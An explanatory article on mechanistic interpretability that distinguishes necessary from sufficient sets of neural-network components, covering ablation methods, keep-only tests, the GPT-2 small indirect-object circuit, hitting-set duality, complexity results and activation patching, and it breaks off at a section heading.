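# Necessary and sufficient components in neural networks: why a core subset can be needed yet fail to recover performance

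## Model components and how they are switched off

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its answers, often find a handful of parts whose loss ruins a task but which do the task badly when the rest of the network is switched off. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) reports an example from scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov extracted a compact piece of the network, split it into 64 parts and switched them off one at a time. Four parts accounted for 66.2% of the total damage. With only those four running, accuracy at sorting blood cells into their developmental branches was 0.572, compared with 0.820 with all 64.

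### The running sum inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It is simply a sum:

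final stream = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A final matrix turns the stream at the last token into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

Attention heads move information from one token to another. A head multiplies the stream at each token by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more weight that earlier token gets. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It passes the token's vector through simple units called neurons and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small, a language model with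 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

Each component adds one term to a sum, so a researcher can remove that term and leave the rest of the network running. But the removal is a simple subtraction only at the point where the component adds its output. Later components take the altered sum as input and compute something different, so the performance lost by removing two components together may not equal the two separate losses added together.

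Code that switches off a single attention head must do so before the heads' results are mixed. Standard software lays these results side by side in a row and multiplies the whole row by a single output matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to adding up the heads one by one. Each head has its own slice of the row until this multiplication, which mixes all the heads in the layer into every number. Zeroing a slice afterwards therefore doesn't isolate any individual head, though a published ranking based on this error could look normal. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that made this error. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated effects for the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

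### Connections and factors as components

A component here means any part of a network that a researcher can switch off separately. Heads and MLP layers are the most common choices, but a component can also be a connection between two of them. When an early head adds something to the residual stream, every later component can read it. A researcher can change what one later head receives from the early head while everything else gets the usual output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this as patching the path between two components. Because a head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, a researcher can also change the input to just one of these.

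Kendiukhov's 64 parts are factors of a weight matrix. Any matrix equals a sum of very simple matrices, each of which looks for one pattern in the input and produces one fixed pattern in the output. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, finds these pieces and orders them by size. Kendiukhov applied it to the matrix of one scGPT attention head, which takes in and puts out values for 1,200 genes, and kept the 64 largest pieces:

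output ≈ (x · r₁) w₁ + (x · r₂) w₂ + … + (x · r₆₄) w₆₄

Here x is the cell's gene activity, r is a list of weights for the genes a factor responds to, and w is the list of values the factor outputs, scaled by how well x matches r. Dropping a factor removes one term from the sum, just as dropping a head removes one term from the residual stream, except that the factors are all inside a single matrix.

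The number of components depends heavily on the choice of unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers in the language models they studied, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Whatever the unit, researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of components and connections that they propose explains one behaviour.

### What takes the place of a missing part

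Later layers expect a value from every component, so switching one off means putting something uninformative in its place. This is ablation. The common versions are easiest to compare by splitting a component's output on an input x into two pieces, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

output(x) = m + d(x)

A component's output on an input x can be written as m + d(x), where m is its average output over a reference set of inputs and d(x) is the difference from that average. Zero ablation replaces the whole output with zeros, which removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps m and removes d(x). Resample ablation runs the model on another input x′ and inserts the component's output from that run, m + d(x′), which is an ordinary output for the component but comes from a different input.

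Suppose a head copies the name "Mary" to the end of a sentence. Under zero ablation, it contributes nothing. Under mean ablation, it contributes an average over many names, which is enough to indicate that a name belongs there but not which one. Under resample ablation, it might contribute "Alice".

Setting a component's output to zero is the simplest way to switch it off and probably the hardest to defend. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. They also found zero ablation noisy. Huang adds that an output of exactly zero never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than the lost computation.

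For averaging and resampling, the researcher must choose which inputs to use. Averaging preserves any property that all the reference inputs share. If the other input differs from the original only in a name, resampling affects only the components that handle names. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this as an advantage, since it lets a researcher test for one kind of information at a time. It also means that a circuit's measured quality can vary considerably with the method, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports.

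### Removing a few components, or keeping only a few

The reference score is the intact model's score. A researcher can ablate a few components and measure how far the score falls, or ablate all but a few and measure how much of the score remains. The second procedure is called the keep-only test. In both procedures, v(S) denotes the score when only the components in the set S are on.

Take a network with just four components, A, B, C and D, and some invented scores:

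| Components kept (S) | Components ablated | v(S) | What the measurement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | none | 0.90 | the intact model |
| B, C, D | A | 0.60 | ablation of A alone |
| C, D | A, B | 0.15 | removal of A and B together |
| A, B | C, D | 0.40 | keep-only test of A and B |
| none | A, B, C, D | 0.10 | the floor, with everything off |

Removing A and B measures v({C, D}), while keeping only A and B measures v({A, B}), and the first value does not determine the second. In the table's example, the network scores little better than the floor without A and B, but with only A and B it reaches less than half of the intact score. Loosely speaking, the pair is necessary but not sufficient, though exact definitions need a threshold for each term. The table shows five of the 16 possible subsets of four components, and ten components would have 1,024 subsets.

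Resampled replacement values vary from draw to draw, so v(S) is usually an average. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, define the corresponding quantity as an expected loss, where lower is better:

L(S) = average over Z of loss( f(x on S, Z elsewhere), y )

In this formula, f is the model, y is the correct answer, and Z is the set of randomly drawn background values that replace everything outside S. The model is not retrained for each subset, so L(S) measures how much the existing model relies on the parts in S, not how well a new model could do with those parts alone.

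Papers use different terms. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies attention heads, uses "faithfulness" for the share of full accuracy that survives a keep-only test and "knockout" for the relative drop when the selected heads are switched off. More importantly, a keep-only test nearly always switches off only the other components of a chosen kind. Wang and colleagues switched off attention heads but left every MLP layer running. When they separately knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do their task. A set of heads that passes their keep-only test therefore does so with help from the MLP layers.

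### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice, while the indirect object, Mary, appears once. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

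The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For GPT-2 small it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, so a count of correct answers would miss most moderate damage, which lowers the logit difference but leaves the right name ahead.

To ablate a component, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over prompts that had the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, since those prompts all repeat one. The researchers then worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads. In the table below, 9.6 means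 head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | link the second "John" to the first and record where the first one stands |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | reach the same result by linking the second "John" to the word after the first |
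| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | carry this information to the last word and steer the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |

The other ten heads are two negative name-movers, which lower the model's score for the correct name, and eight backup name-movers, which take over the copying mainly when a researcher ablates the regular name-movers.

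The table lists the heads roughly in the order they act. The early heads detect the repetition at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use this information to change the queries of the name-movers. One can cut this connection without altering either head. The S-inhibition heads' output carries two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed each signal separately by feeding in outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where a signal counts as +1 when correct and −1 when reversed, so the position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

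The evidence for the name-movers' role is fairly direct. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the vector for a name by a name-mover's weights, that name appeared among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with below 20% for an average head.

In the keep-only test, which ablates every head outside the circuit, the circuit's 26 heads reached 87% of the intact model's score, falling 0.46 short. That is a good result for such a small part of the model, but Wang and colleagues also reported that the circuit failed their most demanding tests.

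The IOI task remains the standard test bed, even though GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and the 2022 circuit dates from the field's early history. The task is practical because, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes, the answer is a single token and researchers can vary the names, places and sentence patterns at will. More importantly, researchers can check new methods against the 2022 results. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes IOI as the most replicated task in circuit discovery and checks its algorithms by comparing the heads they find with the known roles. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) also includes the task, with 43 sentence templates instead of the original 15. As late as November 2026, He, Wu and colleagues used it in *Same behavior, different mechanism* to measure all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small.

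Scores from different IOI studies are not directly comparable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an intact logit difference of 2.57 in the same model, one point below the 2022 figure. A one-point drop is therefore a larger share of the intact score in the 2026 study, so it is safer to compare each result with the intact score from its own study.

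## What it means for a set of components to be necessary or sufficient

Both words become exact once a researcher chooses a threshold t, the lowest score that still counts as doing the task. With N for all the components under study, and v(S) as before:

S is sufficient if v(S) ≥ t

S is necessary if v(N without S) < t

Suppose t is 0.80 in the invented four-component network above. The pair {A, B} is then necessary, because the network scores 0.15 without it, but insufficient, because the pair scores 0.40 alone.

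### The complement rule

Removing a set is the same experiment as keeping only the rest, so a set is necessary exactly when the components outside it are insufficient. A core is therefore needed yet insufficient when neither the core nor the rest can do the task alone, that is, when v(core) and v(rest) both fall below the threshold t.

The finding is symmetrical, which is easy to miss. If four of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads are needed yet insufficient, then so are the other 140. All four combinations can occur:

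| | The rest alone reaches t | The rest alone falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The core alone reaches t | core sufficient, not necessary | core sufficient and necessary |
| The core alone falls short | core neither | core necessary, not sufficient |

A core is necessary exactly when the remaining components are insufficient, but only if both tests use the same components, replacement values and threshold. This rule may fail if a researcher removes the core with zero ablation but uses mean ablation in the keep-only test. It can also fail if the thresholds differ. Suppose a set counts as necessary if removing it pushes the score below 0.30, and as sufficient if it reaches 0.80 alone. If the remaining components score 0.50, they are insufficient, yet the core is not necessary.

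### A core can fall short with no interaction at all

A network that scores 100 points might have four core components that contribute 15 points each and twenty others that contribute 2 points each, with every contribution independent of the rest. If adequate performance requires at least 90 points, the core is insufficient because it scores only 60 alone, but it is necessary because the network scores only 40 without it.

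This network is ordinary. Ablating components one at a time would lower performance by 15 points for each of the four core components and by 2 points for each of the other twenty. The core components would account for 60% of the total damage, and the other 40 points would be spread across twenty components, none of which stands out.

Whether a core counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 50, the same core is both. At 40, the remaining components reach the threshold without the core, so the core is still sufficient but no longer necessary. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the labels and not the scores.

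Four scores are enough to check whether the core and the rest simply add up:

v(all) − v(core) − v(rest) + v(none)

The same expression in a different order is easier to interpret:

[v(all) − v(rest)] − [v(core) − v(none)]

The left bracket is what the core contributes when the rest is on, and the right bracket is what it contributes when the rest is off. If the two are equal, the result is zero. Here are three invented networks, all with a threshold of 90:

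| Network | v(all) | v(core) | v(rest) | v(none) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The core works only if the rest is present | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| The core and the rest can do much of the same work | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 | −60 |

The core is needed yet insufficient in all three cases, so we cannot tell from that result alone whether the parts interact. For the four-component network from the previous section, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45, so more than half of the network's 0.80-point rise above the floor appears only when both pairs are on.

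Researchers cannot leave out v(none), because a network with everything ablated may still score well above zero by guessing. On a yes-or-no task, the four scores might be 90, 74, 66 and 50. These correctly give zero, but dropping the last term would give −50 and suggest a large overlap that does not exist. The sign also depends on whether researchers add up scores from keep-only tests or damage from removals, which gives the same number with the opposite sign. A result of zero describes only the two blocks as wholes, since some core components could reinforce parts of the rest while others duplicate them, and the two effects could cancel.

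### Three claims that share the word "necessary"

People use "these components are necessary" for at least three claims:

- Removing the whole set breaks the task.
- Removing any one member hurts the task.
- Each member belongs to every sufficient set.

The definition above covers only the removal of the whole set, so we can infer little from it about individual members. If two heads can each do the same job, the network fails at the task when both are removed but performs almost as well when only one is. A necessary set can also contain components that do nothing, since adding one leaves the set necessary. In the 100-point network, any six of the twenty small components form a necessary set, because removing them lowers the score by 12 points to 88. There are 38,760 such sets, and no component in any of them contributes more than 2 points.

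Saying that a removal "hurts" a task is usually a weaker claim than saying it "breaks" the task. Removing any one of the small components lowers the score to 98, which is still well above the threshold. Kendiukhov's figure of 66.2% for the four scGPT factors is also evidence only about single removals. Whether the other 60 factors can do the task together has to be measured separately.

The claim that a component belongs to every sufficient set is the most demanding of the three. Epidemiologists use "necessary" in this sense. According to *Health and Disease Are Dynamic Complex-Adaptive States*, Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model of disease allows several different sets of causes to each produce an outcome, and a cause is necessary if it appears in all of them.

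Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) distinguish two of these ideas in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. "Circuit ablation" means finding a set whose removal breaks the network in its current configuration. A "necessary circuit" is a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it damages all of them, including any backups. They also describe necessary circuits informally as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. This is stricter than their formal definition, which allows the shared neuron to differ from one sufficient circuit to another.

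### Large sets are nearly always necessary

The whole network is a necessary set, provided that the score with everything off is below the threshold. Half the network usually is too. Suppose a network has 100 components, of which five are individually essential and the other 95 do nothing. A random set of k components is necessary if it happens to include at least one of the five:

chance = 1 − C(95, k) / C(100, k)

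Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance is 23% for a random set of five, 68% for twenty and 97% for fifty. We therefore learn little from finding that the task breaks when we remove twenty components.

The remedy is to remove many random sets of the same size and report how often doing so also breaks the task. Matching the layers too is probably safer, since damage early in a network passes through everything after it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that causality is key for interpretability claims to generalise. They warn that without a precise target, even well-designed metrics may validate structure that is no better than a random baseline.

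A large set can also be sufficient trivially, as the whole network is. Claims of necessity and sufficiency both become more informative as the set gets smaller.

### Minimal sets

A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. A minimal necessary set is a necessary set that contains no smaller necessary set. Take three components, A, B and C, and suppose the task needs A together with at least one of B and C:

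| Set | Does the task work with only this set on? | Does removing this set break the task? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| A | no | yes |
| B | no | no |
| C | no | no |
| A, B | yes | yes |
| A, C | yes | yes |
| B, C | no | yes |
| A, B, C | yes | yes |

The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. The minimal necessary sets are {A} and {B, C}. These two necessary sets are complements of each other, so by the complement rule each is also insufficient.

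The minimal sufficient sets determine the minimal sets whose removal breaks the task, and vice versa. To break the task, a researcher has to remove at least one component from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact can still perform it. Mathematicians call a set that shares at least one member with every set on a list a hitting set. If the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, then {A} and {B, C} each hit both, but {B} misses {A, C}. In the other direction, a set that hits both {A} and {B, C} must contain A and either B or C, which gives back the two minimal sufficient sets.

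Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this duality for the smallest sets and use it in a search method. Small necessary sets, which they call blocking sets, are relatively quick to list because there are few small sets to try. Every sufficient set must include at least one component from each blocking set. If no two of three blocking sets share a component, every sufficient set must therefore have at least three components.

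Hadad and colleagues applied this to small image classifiers, testing blocking sets of up to three components. Some of the circuits they found were exactly the size of the lower bound, so no smaller circuit would suffice in those cases.

A network often has many minimal sufficient sets. In the 100-point network, each one contains all four core components and any fifteen of the twenty small ones, which gives 15,504 possible sets. The four core components are necessary in even the strictest sense because they appear in every such set. No individual small component is necessary in that sense, although the task requires at least fifteen of them.

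### When adding a component makes things worse

The duality assumes that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues call this monotonicity, and they give a toy network in which it fails. The network has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and an ablated component counts as 0.

- v₁ copies x₂.
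- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ.
- v₆ is always 0.

Components v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network's output always equals x₂. Removing only v₂ leaves v₃ uncancelled, so the output is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. v₂ is therefore necessary by the removal test. But v₁ alone gives the correct output, so {v₁} is a sufficient set that doesn't include v₂.

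The complement rule still holds in this example because it follows from the definitions alone, but the hitting-set duality fails because the necessary set {v₂} shares no component with the sufficient set {v₁}. If a component belongs to every sufficient set, removing it always breaks the task, but the converse requires monotonicity.

The same example separates four grades of "minimal":

| Grade | Requirement, besides being sufficient | Example |
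|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one member is a breaking point | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single member breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of members breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller sufficient set exists | v₁ |

Pruning a circuit by testing one component at a time can keep components that only cancel each other. Two members of {v₁, v₂, v₃} do this, but removing any one of the three breaks the set, so the pruning stops.

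Cancellation occurs in trained networks too. For example, adding the indirect-object circuit's two negative name-movers to a set of heads can reduce v(S). In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the formal criteria that Wang and colleagues used for that circuit. They showed that removing components can turn a circuit that fails the completeness criterion into one that passes.

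Hadad and colleagues also found a strict condition that guarantees monotonicity. The circuit must stay close to the full model for every combination of values the ablated components could take, across a whole region of inputs. Adding a component back then only restricts that component to values the guarantee already covers. Researchers usually measure v(S) by averaging over sampled replacement values, which does not guarantee monotonicity, so they have to check whether adding components ever lowers v(S).

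### How hard it is to find these sets

A researcher can test every subset when there are only a handful of components. Adolfi and colleagues asked how the work grows with network size in the worst case. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with neurons as the components, and required the circuit's output to match the network's exactly.

Many of the problems are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The table gives the results for a single input and for all possible inputs.

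| Problem | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient set no larger than a given size | NP-complete | Σᵖ₂-complete |
| Find a set no larger than a given size whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a set no larger than a given size that hits every sufficient set | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient set of any size | polynomial time | open |

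NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check. Good solvers exist for problems of this kind, and researchers could use them. Computer scientists believe the class Σᵖ₂ is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input.

Adolfi and colleagues considered five notions of approximation and showed that finding the smallest sufficient set, the smallest breaking set, or the smallest set that shares a component with every sufficient set is intractable under all of them. These problems remain intractable in shallow networks.

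These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also argue that the automated search Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, which tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal changes little, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit has at least one essential component and may have any number of nonessential ones.

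One of their positive results concerns checking whether any removal of up to k components from a chosen group changes the output on a given input. The computation required can grow very rapidly with the size of the group, but not with the size of the network around it, so exhaustive tests on a small group are practical even in a large model.

Experiments also show that a circuit sufficient for some inputs can fail on others. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues first found circuits by the usual method of checking sampled images. These circuits averaged 12.6 neurons, but only about 19% stayed faithful to the model throughout a small neighbourhood of those images. When the search had to certify the whole neighbourhood, the circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and all of them stayed faithful, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. A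 claim that a circuit is sufficient therefore applies only to particular inputs and replacement values.

### Philosophers' and statisticians' versions

In logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q holds whenever P does, and Q is then necessary for P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. They are not sufficient for it, which shows that a condition can be necessary without being sufficient.

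Most causes are neither necessary nor sufficient, as Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, points out. Experts may conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. But an overturned oil stove could also have started one, and the short circuit would have done nothing without inflammable material nearby. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. More formally, the outcome occurs exactly when

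(A and X) or Y

where A is the cause, X stands for the other conditions it needs, and Y covers every other way to get the outcome. Neither A nor X is enough alone.

Component B in the three-component example fits this description well, since it works only with A, and C could replace it. A also fits, although it is in both minimal sufficient sets and is therefore necessary outright. Mackie explicitly allows for that case. On his account, causes normally seem to be needed yet insufficient, so a core that could do a task with everything else off would be unusual.

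Mackie also observes that we ask causal questions against a background, which he calls a causal field. The answer to "What causes influenza?" depends on whether the question is about people in general or people already exposed to the virus. In a keep-only test, whatever the researcher leaves running alongside the components being tested plays the same role. In Wang and colleagues' test, this included the MLP layers.

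Judea Pearl's definitions, which *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) sets out, replace yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities. Let X be true when the cause is present and Y be true when the outcome occurs:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that Y would have been false without X, given that X and Y were both true.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that Y would have been true with X, given that X and Y were both false.
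- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that Y would be true with X and false without it.

*Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* explains that the probability of necessity allows that other factors may also have been required, as long as the outcome would not have occurred without X.

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure, but a researcher can run the same prompt through a network with and without a set of components S. Suppose the intact model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly. With S ablated, it answers 20 correctly, 18 of which were among the original 90. Ablating S therefore makes 72 of the 90 correct answers wrong, so the probability of necessity is 72/90, or 0.80. Restoring S corrects 72 of the 80 prompts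 that the ablated model fails, so the probability of sufficiency is 72/80, or 0.90.

Both runs had the rest of the network on, so the 0.90 is not a keep-only score, and S alone might still get only 30 prompts right. To get a keep-only score, the researcher would have to compare S on with S off while everything else stays ablated.

### The dispute in biology

In *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) argue that biologists, especially neuroscientists, misapply the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In logic, the phrase defines a class of things. For example, four equal sides and four equal angles are necessary and sufficient for being a square. Biologists use it for a gene or a group of neurons that passes two experiments. The Yoshiharas would replace it with "indispensable and inducing".

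Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the two terms to summarise experiments, not to define anything. A gene is called necessary if disabling it stops the process, which is a loss-of-function experiment. It is called sufficient if extra or misplaced activity of the gene causes the process to occur in excess, or where or when it normally doesn't, which is a gain-of-function experiment. A gene can pass either test and fail the other. If several genes have to work in combination, each is necessary but none is sufficient.

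That defence seems right for genes, but it doesn't apply easily to neural networks. Anderson and Sternberg say that no biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that its DNA would work in a test tube of water, since everyone assumes a living organism around it. The keep-only test is much closer to the test-tube case, because it switches off most of the surrounding system. So a component can be "sufficient" in the geneticists' sense and still fail a keep-only test badly.

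Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that many conditions are sufficient for a behaviour only together. A brainstem structure may be called sufficient for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Lindsay would rather researchers work out the conditions than argue over the label.

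Two of Anderson and Sternberg's distinctions apply to networks. One is between a population of neurons and the individual neurons in it. If silencing a group of neurons stops a behaviour and activating the same group triggers it, different neurons in the group may cause the two results. Likewise, a set of ten attention heads can pass a removal test because of three heads and a keep-only test because of the other seven.

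A necessary component can play a permissive or an instructive role. Petrol is permissive because a car won't move without it, but a full tank doesn't make the car go faster. The accelerator is instructive because it controls the speed. An attention head's role is roughly permissive if later layers use its average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation of that head could ruin performance on the task even if the head carried no information about the input.

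### "Sufficient" to change the output

Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" in another way. In activation patching, a researcher replaces the values of some components and checks whether the output changes. They argue that a successful patch shows only that intervening on the patched set, S, is sufficient to shift the output on average. They call S a control handle, a means of changing the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that S is the mechanism, since other pathways may work equally well, or that the behaviour would fail without S.

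A set of components can be sufficient to change an output while the rest of the network runs, yet fail a keep-only test, which requires the set to produce the right output without the rest. In the indirect-object task, feeding the four S-inhibition heads reversed signals makes GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name, so those heads are sufficient to change the output. They would fail a keep-only test because ablating every other head would remove the name-mover heads they act on.

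An ordinary ablation can also meet Joshi and colleagues' description, because it is an intervention on S that changes the output. "Ablating S is sufficient to break the task" and "S is necessary for the task" can describe the same result.

Joshi and colleagues treat necessity for a particular input as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed. This requirement is easier to meet for a network than for a patient. Once a researcher has fixed the input, the replacement values and everything else in the run, a second run shows whether the component was necessary, although only for those replacement values. Uniqueness is harder to establish because the researcher would have to rule out every other pathway. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of roughly half could be read as a stronger causal claim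 than the method supported.

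## Testing necessity and sufficiency by patching and ablation

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its internal values, and inserts some of them into a run on the other. The prompt that produces the behaviour under study counts as clean and the other as corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching:

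- Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the model needed the clean values to maintain it, so noising tests necessity.
- Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the clean values were enough to restore it, so denoising tests a kind of sufficiency.

Noising is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen second prompt. Noising and denoising often give conflicting results, and neither result implies the other.

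### The Nobel Peace example

Heimersheim and Nanda work through an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters, and the corrupted prompts are random English words. Patching one component at a time gives these results:

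| Patched component | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "Peace" | breaks the completion | no effect, because the head still copies a random word |
| Previous-token head | breaks the completion | no effect, because the last word is still random |
| Neuron | breaks the completion | restores "Prize" |

Noising finds all three components, while denoising finds only the neuron. The vector for "Nobel" matters only through the head, so patching it gives the same results as patching the head.

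The neuron passes the denoising test because its saved output comes from a run in which both words and the head's output were correct, so the saved value already reflects the result of all the earlier steps.

### How denoising differs from a keep-only test

The neuron would fail a keep-only test. Everything else would take corrupted values, so the neuron would compute a new output from two random words. Denoising instead inserts the neuron's output from the clean run.

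After a denoising patch, every later component recomputes from the restored value. A researcher therefore has to restore only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that every route from the input to the output passes through. In the Nobel example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the connection from the head to the neuron then carries the right value. If the researcher instead corrupts everything outside the circuit, all three connections have to stay clean.

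Denoising can show that the restored values are sufficient without showing which components could do the task alone. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream after any layer brings back the clean output exactly, because the later layers receive the same input as in the clean run.

Denoising also tends to be less sensitive than noising. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching with two prompts that differ in only a few ways, which makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit supposedly handles and then noising every component outside it, which is a keep-only test with resampled values.

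They also warn of a false positive that matters especially for denoising. In the corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that merely damages the model can lower that probability, which improves the logit difference without restoring anything. Checking the two answers separately reveals the problem.

### AND, OR and ADDER connections

The Nobel neuron needs both of its inputs, but other components can manage with either of two. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted connections by what happens to a receiving component B when a researcher removes its inputs, A₁ and A₂:

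- AND: B affects the output only if all its inputs are on.
- OR: B has its full effect if at least one input is on.
- ADDER: each input contributes separately, so B's effect shrinks with each removal.

They built a toy transformer for each case, in which two heads feed one unit. With x for the sum of the heads' outputs, the unit computes:

AND: max(0, x − 1)

OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

ADDER: max(0, x)

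In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1 when it is on. In the ADDER version, one head outputs 1 and the other 1.5, so the unit gives 2.5 with both on, 1 or 1.5 with one on, and 0 with neither.

Chen and colleagues then measured the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The table gives the effect on the output remaining after each removal, expressed as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

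| Connection | Both inputs kept | One input removed | Both inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

Noising starts with every input on. Removing one input of an OR connection changes almost nothing because the other keeps the downstream component active, so a search that tests inputs one at a time misses both. Denoising starts with every input off, so restoring one input of an AND connection changes almost nothing because the other is still missing. Both methods detect ADDER connections, since each input has its own effect whether the other is on or off.

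A core subset consists of the components that rank highest when a researcher ablates them one at a time. This is a noising test, so it ranks the inputs of AND and ADDER connections highly and can omit OR inputs. Keeping only the core then removes all the alternatives at once, though each looked dispensable when the others were present. Backup heads can cause the same omission.

The outcome also depends on the search method. A greedy search, which never restores a connection it has removed, discards whichever OR input it tests first, because removing that input alone does no harm. The other input then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients miss both inputs, because they keep all the other connections on.

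### Searching in both directions

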